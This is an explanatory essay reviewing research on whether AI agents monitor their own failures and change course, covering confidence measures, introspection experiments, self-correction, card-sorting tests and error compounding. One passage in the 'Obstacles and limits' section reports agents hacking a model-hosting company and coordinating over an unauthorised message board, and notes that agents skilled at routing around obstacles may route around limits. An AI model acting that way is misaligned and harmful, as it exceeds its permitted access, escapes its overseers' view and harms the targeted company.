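In 2023, programmers began putting language models inside scripts that gave them goals and tools. One of these scripts, AutoGPT, took a goal from the user and prompted the model to divide it into smaller ones. After each attempt, the script called the model again to judge whether the attempt had succeeded, then either tried again or moved on.

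Programs like this suggested that engineers can add executive function around a language model. In an ordinary chat, the user supplies it by having a goal, judging each reply and deciding whether to try a different prompt. On this view, the model resembles a person's fast, automatic thinking, and the program takes over the user's role.

AutoGPT wasn't very good at that job. It often got stuck in loops or strayed from its task, as people with frontal lobe damage sometimes do. One proposed fix was for the script to periodically prompt the model with its main goal and a question about whether its recent steps looked repetitive.

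With such a repair, the script controls when the question comes up, but the model still has to answer it. A model that can't tell a dead end from slow progress will give useless answers however often it is prompted. Another model might answer correctly when prompted but never consider the question otherwise, like the patient who remembers to post her letter only when she sees a postbox. Engineers can help this second model by having the harness supply the reminders, which is much easier than teaching a model to judge its own work.

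This view would gain support if an unchanged model reliably escaped dead ends once a harness prompted it with the right questions, especially if the same harness also worked with other models. The view would look weaker if models needed special training before they could give useful answers, or if trained models did just as well without the questions. Burnell and colleagues would credit the whole system with the ability in any of these cases.

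### Obstacles and limits

Ngo thinks most AI safety researchers would rather build less agentic AGIs first and use them to help make later, more agentic ones safe. Developers could try to make a system less agentic by giving it no lasting goals and no reason to look beyond its current task. But the system would probably still need the ability to abandon a failing method, because a research assistant that never tried a second approach would be of little use.

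That ability can also make a system harder to control. Shakey's programs would have found a way round the door even if somebody had shut it to keep the robot out, because they checked only whether the plan could still work. An agent that is good at working around obstacles may also work around limits, unless it treats the two differently.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

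Monitoring could also help an agent respect the limits people set. An agent that checks whether its last step worked could also check whether its next step is allowed, and drop the plan if it isn't. Ngo points out that a highly agentic AI with the goal of staying subordinate to people might never try to gain influence over them. But whether an agent uses its abilities this way depends on its propensities, so it could score above every human in all ten of DeepMind's faculties and still ignore those limits.

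## Do current AI models notice when they are going wrong?

Before an agent can drop a failing plan, it has to detect that the plan is failing. Researchers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which a language model answers a question and gives its confidence in the answer. That confidence can be useful in two ways, and a model's confidence may be useful in only one of them.

### Measuring confidence

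Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Sensitivity is how much higher a model's confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first states 70% confidence every time. It is calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right, but insensitive, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The second states 90% confidence on its 70 right answers and 20% on its 30 wrong ones. It is miscalibrated, because the answers it rates at 90% are always right and those it rates at 20% are always wrong. Its average confidence is 69%, so a test that only compared average confidence with accuracy would miss the miscalibration.

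The second model is far more useful for deciding when to try again. If its harness made it redo every answer with confidence below 50%, it would redo all 30 errors and nothing else. The first model would have to redo everything or nothing. A user can also easily correct the second model's miscalibration by reading 90% as certainly right and 20% as certainly wrong, but no such conversion helps with the first model.

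One measure of sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 50% and the second 100%. But this score also depends on how good the model is at the task itself, so psychologists use a measure that takes task performance into account. Suppose the task is to judge whether statements are true. The first step is to measure how well the model separates true statements from false ones:

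*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

H is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and F is the share of false statements it calls true. z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

The second step is to look only at the confidence ratings and measure how well they separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need for its confidence to separate them equally well. The two numbers give a ratio:

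*M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′*

If meta-d′ is 1 in this example, the ratio is 0.5, and the model's confidence is less informative than the evidence behind its answers would allow. A ratio of 1 means the confidence captures all of that evidence. The ratio can exceed 1 if the confidence draws on information the answer didn't use, such as a mistake the model detects after answering.

Liu and colleagues report ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 in a study that asked leading models to state their confidence, and 0.85 to 1.05 in one that calculated confidence from the probabilities small models gave to their words. The studies used different models, so the gap may not be due to the method alone. But the method clearly matters, because a scale from 0 to 20 gave better ratios than a scale from 0 to 100, where more than three quarters of the stated ratings fell on three values. The choice of measure matters too.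 In another study, the ratio ranked the models in exactly the opposite order from the simpler measure of sensitivity.

### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models can use knowledge of their own abilities. The benchmark covers 16 models from eight laboratories and has 5,000 questions in eight subjects. Wang looked for signs of doubt in the models' answers and also had the models bet points on an answer, decline to answer, choose between an easy and a hard question, or pass a question to a tool or a person.

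The models were bad at predicting how well they would do on tasks that combine two subjects. In the larger version of this test, which covers all 28 pairs of subjects, every model averaged above 73% confidence but below 54% accuracy. This matters for agents because most real projects combine several skills.

Another experiment gave the models 597 tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills. Wang counted how often a model went ahead alone on a part in one of its weaker subjects and got it wrong. A subject counted as weak if the model's earlier accuracy in it was below that model's median.

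| What the model had | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| Its own scores in each subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores, with instructions to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that used the scores to decide for it | 14.3% |

Giving the models their scores made no real difference, although instructions helped somewhat. This resembles goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but don't follow it. Wang concludes that the models know something about their weaknesses but fail to act on it, so the main problem is control rather than monitoring.

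The last row overstates the outside program's benefit. The program took tasks in weak subjects away from the model, and a task the model never attempts can't count as its confident failure, but somebody else still has to do it. When Wang used a realistic helper that was right only about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a much smaller gain. Nearly 39% of the tasks the program took away were ones the model would not have failed.

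There is also reason to doubt that the models monitored themselves well. Wang compared the program with a rule that skipped the same number of tasks, about 48%, but chose the ones in which the model had the least confidence. This left a confident failure rate of 31.7%. Skipping 48% of tasks at random would leave roughly half of the original failures, or about 30%. The models' confidence about individual tasks therefore seems to have been almost useless for predicting these failures, even if they had a rough idea of which subjects they were bad at.

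Twenty people who tried the tasks had no confident failures, but they did so well on the original questions that they had hardly any weak subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading commercial model in the study, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

### Can models detect their own internal states?

A model might have information about its own processing that never appears in its text. As it reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers have tested whether models can report or change them.

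Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed a method called neurofeedback. In the human version, people watch a score based on their brain activity and try to move it, for instance by imagining something pleasant while they look at pictures of spiders. For language models, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a direction in the space of possible activations. One such direction best separates sentences about moral behaviour from sentences about immoral behaviour.
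2. They run sentences through the model and label each one 0 or 1, depending on where its activations fall along that direction.
3. They show the model up to 256 of these sentences with their labels, but don't explain what the labels mean.
4. They ask the model to label a new sentence, or to write one that will get a given label.

Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models can monitor and control their own internal activity. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families could often do both, and improved with more examples. They did best with a direction in that activity related to morality, and worse with directions that had no clear meaning. The researchers concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their activity.

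Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that this doesn't require access to the activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are mostly about kindness, a model can learn the pattern from the text and write another kind sentence. When they removed the examples and had models repeat a fixed sentence, they found no reliable control over the activations.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection. A model wrote a sentence, received a score based on its activations, and tried to raise or lower the score with its next sentence. In other sessions, a second model wrote the sentences, but the score still came from the first model's activations. If models have special access to their own activations, they should be able to move their own scores more than an equally capable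 second model can.

After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models had barely moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, so they probably succeeded because they were good at guessing what kind of sentence was wanted.

Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence the same, so that a model could change its score only by processing the words differently. Three of ten models managed this, but the effect was tiny, with a difference of at most two points between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so much larger models might do better.

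Stronger evidence for monitoring comes from experiments that change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes too. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with states that represent beliefs in Gemma and Llama models. The models' reports shifted with the states, which shouldn't happen if the models were only matching patterns in the text.

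In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations while it was running. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported one immediately and named the concept. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

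Later work supports the finding but makes it harder to interpret. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with open models and examined a simpler explanation, that an altered model detects unusual text in its context and infers that something is wrong. Rivera and Africa gave a model a little extra training, after which it detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, including ones absent from its training, with no false alarms. Ordinary models may therefore have a low detection rate because they haven't been trained for the task.

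A monitor that misses most failures can still be worth having if it rarely raises false alarms. In the earlier worked example, a sign that appeared in only a fifth of failing attempts would save an average of 4.5 minutes per look, compared with 22.5 for a perfect sign. But an injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and a model that can detect one may not be able to detect that it has spent three hours on the wrong theory.

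### Errors in a model's own output

A model can look for mistakes in its written work by rereading it, without access to its activations. But in an early study from 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked whether models fail to correct their own errors because they can't recognise them. Tsui put the same error either in the model's own earlier output or in a user's message, and compared how often the model corrected it. The difference, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026). Commercial models had it too, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made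 themselves, rather than planted errors, and found the same problem.

So the models could recognise many of these errors but didn't correct them in their own work. Tsui found that they used words that signal a correction much more often when the error came from a user (179.5% more on one set of maths problems). When Tsui inserted a word such as "But" or "However" after a model's own error, the model corrected itself more often. The models probably didn't correct their own errors because the text they learned from contains few examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it.

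This suggests that a harness could easily repair the problem by inserting the word or by showing the model its work as if somebody else had written it. *Cross-Context Review* proposes the second approach, in which one session produces the work and a fresh one reviews it, but it doesn't measure whether the blind spot disappears.

Reasoning models often question their own steps without being prompted, and sometimes go back to an earlier one, so Huang's result shouldn't be read as a limit on language models in general. But a model can write "wait, let me check" without having detected a problem. Liu and colleagues describe research in which such reflections often had little effect on a model's confidence. In another study, which used only digit-manipulation tasks, long reasoning improved models' answers but made them worse at judging whether their answers were right. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1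 couldn't keep track of how long its own reasoning was.

Reflection can also do harm. One study found that, when prompted to reflect, reasoning models with fewer than about seven to nine billion parameters fixed some errors but introduced new ones.

### Is it really metacognition?

Liu and colleagues find evidence on both sides and conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. Models are usually overconfident, and one group of researchers found that models, unlike people, have trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how well they did. This would be a serious weakness in an agent, since repeated failure is among the best reasons to abandon a plan. But GPT-5, unlike the older GPT-4o, was about as accurate as people at reporting how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision. When predicting the results of American football games, some commercial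 models were even better than people at giving higher confidence to correct predictions than to incorrect ones, although such experiments often used fewer than 50 examples.

Researchers disagree partly because their studies used different models, tasks and ways of asking for confidence. They also disagree about what should count as metacognition. Some think that models only imitate how people write about doubt. Liu and colleagues reply that metacognition can be defined by its function and need not involve consciousness. If expressions of doubt reliably accompany mistakes, even on unfamiliar tasks, they can help an agent change its plan, whatever their origin.

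In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova makes a more specific objection to calling a model's self-reports introspection. People who introspect can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but not about whose hunger it is. She argues that a model can be wrong about whose state it is reporting, because its reports rest on public text that would equally support a judgement about another system.

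Zakharova's main example is an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They had a model write something and then estimate its own temperature, which it often did correctly. Zakharova points out that the model could have done this by examining the style of the text. She compares it to asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and then judge from the paragraph whether the writer was anxious. The person could judge a stranger's paragraph in the same way. She suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than they judge the output of other models.

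The objection works well against the temperature experiment, and Baldelli and colleagues' first result is the kind we would expect if it were right. It works less well against concept injection, because a model that reports the injection immediately hasn't yet written anything that would reveal it. Zakharova's other objections would still apply, including that a model has no lasting self that could introspect.

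Text that others can also read may be enough for noticing a failing plan, though. The programmer could see from her list of cache changes that she was getting nowhere, and so could a colleague who read it. An agent likewise has a record of its commands and their results in its context window. If another model can judge that record just as well, a developer can use that model as the monitor. Tsui's findings suggest that a model may criticize work better when the work appears to be someone else's.

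Activations may still contain useful information that the model doesn't use. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers trained a small program to read a model's activations and decide when the model should use a tool. The decisions improved, but the added program did the monitoring, not the model.

### Judging a task before it is finished

Nearly all these tests concern single answers. An agent halfway through a project has to judge whether work it hasn't done yet will succeed, which is harder. Its context window may also contain its own earlier mistakes, which can affect its later steps.

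In some studies, models predict whether they will succeed at a task before they begin. According to Liu and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues found that leading models' predictions are better than chance but don't improve as the models become familiar with a task. Reasoning models were no better at predicting their success than other models. Further research found that predictions are especially poor for hard or unfamiliar tasks, where an agent most needs to know whether to continue. Models also had trouble deciding when to persist with one problem and when to move on to another.

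Research on agents that search for information comes closer to the programmer's situation. Sun and colleagues observed that these agents often fail because nothing detects when their searches or reasoning become unreliable, not only because they reason badly. They added two monitors. A fast one checks whether the agent's reasoning agrees with the evidence it has found. When the two disagree, a slower monitor uses records of past experience to propose a correction. This again puts part of the monitoring outside the model's ordinary reasoning.

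Upreti and colleagues argue that most current agent designs have no part that monitors a whole run. Agents may reflect on a step and retry it, but that usually corrects one answer without changing the overall plan. They propose tests for the missing ability but haven't run them. One test would give agents unsolvable tasks and record whether they detect this without a prompt. It would also need hard but solvable tasks, because otherwise an agent that gave up on everything difficult would get a perfect score.

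A test of an agent's predictions partway through a task would also have to account for the number of steps taken. Long runs often fail, so an agent could predict failure just by counting its steps. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the agent's confidence at a given step, such as step 30, is higher in runs that later succeed than in runs that later fail.

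## Do current AI models change course when an approach fails?

Wang's experiments suggested that a model can have some information about its weaknesses and still not act on it. Changing course takes control as well as monitoring. Psychologists have long tested control as part of the executive functions, and researchers have recently given some of the same tests to language models.

### Card sorting and other tests designed for people

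*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models did better than people on most tests of working memory. They repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people usually manage about seven. When they had to remember numbers while checking sums, they scored 92% to 99%, compared with about 53% for people. They did less well when they had to keep replacing old information. In one such test, the participant says whether each letter matches the one shown two turns earlier. People score about 91%, and all six models scored lower.

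The models did much worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. They sorted 102 cards with feedback after each one, and the sorting rule changed without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults sort about 77% of the cards correctly. With instructions like those people get, seven of the eight models scored between 30% and 41%, and the other scored 12%. Picking colour, shape or number at random for each card would score about 33%. Two of the eight models received the cards as pictures, which gave them no clear advantage.

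De Langis and colleagues then told the models to keep the same rule after "correct" and try a different one after "incorrect". The best score rose to only 52%. A short program that followed these two instructions would get more than 80% of the cards right. It would make an average of two errors each time the rule changed, because it would first apply the old rule, and each guess after that would have an even chance of being right. The models had everything they needed to do the same, so their failure looks rather like goal neglect.

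The models' errors seem to come mainly from failing to learn and keep using the current rule, rather than from perseveration, which is continuing to use the old one. They used the previous rule by mistake on at most 10% of the cards, compared with 12% for healthy adults, but made other errors on 39% to 81% of the cards, compared with 9% for the adults. De Langis and colleagues explain that the models never learned a rule well enough to persist with it. Some models improved slightly over the first few cards after a rule change and then got worse, although the rule was still the same.

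Reasoning models did not reliably do better. With the strategy explained, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B scored 53%, compared with 39% for the older Qwen2-7B. A version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the ordinary version. The reasoning models often wrote more than 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) without reaching an answer, and sometimes invented cards. At one point Qwen3-8B wrote that its rule had just been correct, then added "But maybe the rule changed?", although its instructions were to keep a rule that worked.

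Reasoning helped far more on a test of attention, in which the model has to respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore the letters around it. When the other letters suggested the wrong response, reasoning raised Llama's score from 47% to 91%, compared with 93% to 96% for people. But each row is a separate question, whereas the card test requires a model to use feedback over a long series of turns.

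### A missing ability or an unsuitable test?

Tests designed for people can also make a model look better than it is. In *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*, Zhang, Qiu and Zhao gave several to GPT-4o. It made no errors on a test that requires people to respond to some signals and hold back on others. People make mistakes because they get into the habit of responding quickly, but GPT-4o was under no such pressure. On a test that alternates between two tasks, people take longer when the task changes than when it repeats, while GPT-4o took about the same time either way. Like Miyake and colleagues' shifting tests, though, this second test shows little about deciding when to switch.

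The card test is more informative, because it doesn't depend on speed and the models had every card and every answer in their context windows. Their low scores show that they couldn't use simple feedback consistently over many turns. But the scores also depended on how the instructions were presented. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 41% when the strategy was explained in ordinary text and 20% when the information was arranged under headings. If layout can halve a score, the test partly measures how well a model handles an unfamiliar format.

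The models were also fairly small, and none came out in 2026. Larger models could have the same weakness in 2025, since GPT-5 scored zero on rule-switching when Hendrycks and colleagues assessed it. But none of these results shows how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

### How training produces backtracking

Reasoning models sometimes backtrack, which means that they return to an earlier point in their working and try something else. Reinforcement learning can produce this habit without anyone teaching it directly. Developers use problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks, and repeat three steps:

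1. The model writes many attempts at each problem.
2. The program checks the final answers.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write attempts like those that ended in a right answer.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and starts 60 of them with a method that can't work. It backtracks in six of the 60 and gets the right answer in three of those six. The other 54 fail. All three recoveries include backtracking, so rewarding correct answers makes backtracking more likely next time. If the model had never backtracked, all 60 would have failed and there would have been no recoveries to reward. A model therefore needs to backtrack at least occasionally before this kind of training can strengthen the habit.

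According to *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), Gandhi and colleagues (2025) look for four habits in models' reasoning: backtracking, checking one's work, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal.

Rewarding right answers can also strengthen useless doubt. A model that starts correctly, writes "wait", checks everything twice and then gives the right answer earns the same reward as one that answers directly. Oh and Gobet describe a remedy by De Sabbata and colleagues, who trained models with a reward that includes a charge for length:

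*reward = ln(chance of the right answer with the reasoning) − ln(chance without it) − charge per token × number of tokens*

If the reasoning raises the chance of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the first two terms come to about 1.39. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the reward is 0.89 for 500 tokens of reasoning and −0.61 for 2,000. This reward is a version of Russell and Wefald's value of computation. Models trained with it wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. It discourages wasted reasoning in general, but it doesn't directly teach a model which line of reasoning to drop.

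### Giving up too late and too early

A model can stick with a poor approach once it has started. Oh and Gobet cite work by Luo and colleagues, who found that performance falls by nearly 20% when models begin badly, and that later checking rarely helps them recover. Luo and colleagues call this the "prefix dominance trap". One possible reason is that a language model continues the text it already has, including its own poor start.

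*Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) tests a way to prevent bad starts. A small Llama model first rated a problem's difficulty and chose one of 20 strategies, then solved the problem and graded its own solution. If the average grade was below 0.85, it started again with the feedback, for at most three attempts. The model solved 75.4% of 659 school maths problems this way, compared with 68.4% when it repeatedly criticised and revised an answer and 67.1% when it generated several answers and checked them.

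Most of the gain seems to have come from choosing a better approach at the start. The model solved about 70% of the problems on its first attempt, so later attempts added only about five percentage points. It also had outside help, because the list of strategies came from earlier work in which GPT-4 sorted problems from the same collection by the skills they needed. Oh calls the results preliminary. They suggest that a model with good advice about where to start has less need to change course, but they give little evidence of how well it can change course when it needs to.

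The opposite failure, which researchers call underthinking, is switching approaches so often that the model never finishes a line of reasoning. Suppose the right method takes 20 steps, and the model has a 10% chance of abandoning its current approach after each step. It will complete the method in about 12% of its attempts, compared with about 67% if the chance of switching is 2%.

Making a model more persistent can help a lot, but it also keeps the model on wrong methods for longer. A model with a 10% chance of leaving at each step drops a hopeless method after ten steps on average, while one with a 2% chance takes 50. Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld face the same trade-off. To avoid both leaving good methods too early and staying on bad ones too long, a model must be more likely to leave a bad method than a good one, which requires some information about how well the method is working.

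Qwen3-8B's output questioned a rule that had just worked, which is a small example of switching for no good reason. The ordinary models in the card test similarly failed to stick with rules they had begun to follow.

### How people and models check their reasoning

Li and colleagues compared the written reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud. They used GPT-4.1 to label 28 features of the reasoning, including five "meta-cognitive controls": awareness of one's own abilities, awareness of the situation, choosing a strategy, managing goals, and evaluating progress. For the direct comparison, people and 15 of the models worked on the same 30 problems.

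All five controls appeared in both the people's and the models' reasoning. After adjusting for length, Li and colleagues found that most features were more common in the models' reasoning, and only the two kinds of awareness were clearly more common in the people's. The real difference in awareness may be larger, because people who think aloud leave out steps they do automatically.

The two groups differed more when they got an answer wrong. People devoted 25% of their reasoning to the five controls when they were wrong and 17% when they were right. Some said they weren't good at this type of problem. Models checked their work less when they were wrong, devoting a 71% smaller share of their reasoning to verifying individual steps and a 44% smaller share to evaluating overall progress than when they were right.

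This doesn't prove that more checking would have helped the models, since a problem that is hard to solve may also be hard to check. People were more self-aware and still got these problems wrong, but they could have used that awareness to decide to ask for help or move on. An observer also had less warning when the models failed, because their reasoning stayed almost as coherent as before, while people's became much less coherent.

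People attended more to their goals and limits on open-ended problems, which have no fixed procedure, than on well-defined ones. Models did the opposite, and they also checked their work much less on the open-ended problems. Li and colleagues point out that we would expect this pattern if models learned to check themselves by training on problems with checkable answers. If they are right, a model may be much slower to drop a failed business plan than a failed proof.

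Li and colleagues also tried telling models how to organise their reasoning, for example by identifying the conflicting positions in a dilemma before proposing solutions. This raised the accuracy of the five strongest models by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, but it did not help the weakest models overall. The researchers conclude that capable models have reasoning skills that they don't use without guidance. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the guidance and supplied the reference answers for problems that had no checkable answer, so some of the gain may just mean that the models' answers became more like Claude's.

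### When "wait" means a change of approach

How often a model backtracks doesn't show how well it recovers. On the 30 shared problems, models backtracked more in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, with average scores of 0.34 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2. People backtracked about equally often in both. But in Li and colleagues' larger collection, backtracking was associated with failure on problems that call for a fixed procedure, such as arithmetic. Both patterns make sense because a model has to backtrack to recover from a bad start, but also has more reason to backtrack when it is making no progress.

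A model's statement that it is changing course is weak evidence that it will. An agent fixing a bug might write "Wait, maybe it isn't the cache" and then empty the cache again. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) proposes judging models by whether they correct their output, regardless of what happens inside them. In its test, a model writes new puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, without copying existing ones. The model then reflects on its work and tries again, so that researchers can compare the criteria it stated with what it changed. The paper reports systematic failures on this task. Many earlier reports of successful reflection came from tasks with one right answer and a clear sign of error, such as a failed software test.

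An agent may correct its answer without changing its approach. Its next actions should count as a change of approach only if they test a different explanation or use a different method. For example, an agent that has been adjusting a cache would change its approach by reading the database query, but not by cutting the cache's time limit from ten minutes to five. The agent should also stay with the new approach long enough to learn something from it.

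Even then, the agent may have switched by chance. To test this, researchers could copy its record from just before the switch, make a second version with signs of progress in place of the last few failures, and run the agent many times from each. If it turns to the database equally often from both, the failures didn't cause the switch. Researchers could also compare the agent's results with those of an agent that starts again with the same amount of computing time, since the worked example showed how much restarts alone can achieve.

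### Replanning by web agents

When an agent uses websites, every click leaves a record, so what the agent says can be more easily distinguished from what it does. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of a shop's nearest branch. They mainly used GPT-5-nano, a small model, but also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are similar in cost.

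The agent divided the task into subgoals, then tried to achieve each one by clicking, typing or searching. A separate call to a model judged whether it had succeeded. If the agent kept failing at a subgoal, the harness gave it one chance to make a new plan, either continuing from the last subgoal it had achieved or starting over.

Replanning substantially improved GPT-5-nano's success rate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The new plans worked better even though they were less like plans written by people. When the agent planned in ordinary language, the share of plan steps that exactly matched the human plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from its first attempt what it could do on the website.

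This is evidence that a model can make a better plan once it is told that the old one has failed, but not that it would detect the failure by itself. The instructions for replanning stated that the previous plan had not succeeded, and the harness controlled when to stop, so the model only had to choose what to do next. The improvement is the difference between results before and after replanning, so part of it may come from having a second attempt.

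The agents' behaviour within each subgoal gives less reason for confidence. About 34% of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page, and in about 10% of its failures it repeated the same action more than three times. When it was stuck, it often changed course by running a web search or going straight to a new address. That sometimes got it out of a dead end, but often the new approach was worse. Of the addresses it tried, 32% didn't exist, and about 17% of all its actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use.

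Even with plans based on human experts' work, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, so better plans wouldn't have prevented most of the failures. The three models tested were chosen partly for their low cost, and stronger models may behave quite differently.

### Meta-reflection

In the card test and the web tasks, the old approach stops working and feedback shows the failure. Fleig-Goldstein's idea of meta-reflection covers a less obvious case, in which the old strategy may still work but a change in the task's constraints makes another one better.

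Other researchers use the term "meta-reflection" differently. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) adapts seven psychological tests for language models and lists meta-reflection among the weakest abilities of models at the time. They mostly reacted to recent results and missed the overall structure of the task. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), meta-reflection is a compulsory review every 50 turns, in which a research agent examines its past work as if it were an outside expert. The system reminds agents that miss a review. For the review, it temporarily replaces the agent's model with GPT-5.5, which the researchers found more rigorous and neutral. An agent might well change direction afterwards, but the system would have triggered the review and a different model would have made the judgement.

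A test of Fleig-Goldstein's version would have to leave both to the agent. Suppose an agent has learned to fix bugs in the online shop by changing a setting and reloading the page, and the company then limits it to five reloads an hour. The old method still works, but reading the database logs is now much faster. An agent capable of meta-reflection would start reading the logs without being prompted and fix bugs about as quickly as before. Other runs should include an irrelevant limit, such as five emails an hour. Otherwise, an agent that changed its method after every announcement would pass.

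## How do AI agents stay on course over long tasks?

An agent might fix the bug in the online shop in thirty steps. Rebuilding the whole shop might take three thousand, with a hundred times as many chances to make a mistake. The record of the agent's actions also grows until it no longer fits in the context window. A long task therefore tests whether an agent can catch its mistakes and remember what it learned from them.

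### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, so that a single one ruins the task. Its chance of getting through n steps is p multiplied by itself n times, which shrinks quickly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length H at which the agent succeeds with probability s:

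*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

For a 50% chance of success, the formula gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Length of task in steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long.

The formula leaves out correction, which can matter as much as accuracy. If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes, the chance that a step leaves a lasting mistake falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that is 99% accurate and repairs nine mistakes in ten therefore reaches 693 steps, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. This assumes that repairs take no extra steps and that the agent can still undo the damage when it finds the mistake, which it can't do if, for example,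 it has already emailed the wrong price to every customer.

### The effect of an agent's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. Each model got a list of common five-letter words, with a number for each word. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning and no information from outside the list.

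Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate as a run went on, contrary to the formula's assumption that an error is equally likely at every step.

Models could become less accurate over a long task because the text grows longer or because it already contains mistakes. To test these separately, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Many models did worse than at the start even when the record contained no mistakes, so length does some harm. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate when the record contained no mistakes,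 but less accurate when it did.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The "prefix dominance trap", in which a poor start spoils the rest of a model's reasoning, may have the same cause.

Reasoning removed the effect in the models tested. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers at once, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add up 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

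The change has two likely explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, which may weaken its habit of continuing whatever came before. The reasoning models also worked without their reasoning from earlier turns, and what they wrote didn't refer to their earlier answers.

If the second explanation is right, these models avoided the harm by attending less to earlier turns. That works for sums, because a wrong answer in turn 40 doesn't help a model with turn 41. A debugging agent can't do the same, because it has to learn from its failed attempts without imitating them.

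Telling models to check their earlier work did not solve the problem. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures in one test, 33% in another and 48% in the third. These figures are rough because judging whether a step in such a task was a mistake is often subjective. The main experiments used only models from 2025 or earlier.

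### Managing the context window

An agent's record can therefore help it or mislead it, and sooner or later there is too much of it. Something has to determine what stays in view. Van Duijn and colleagues list the management of an agent's state among the harness's jobs, but the model usually makes some of the choices:

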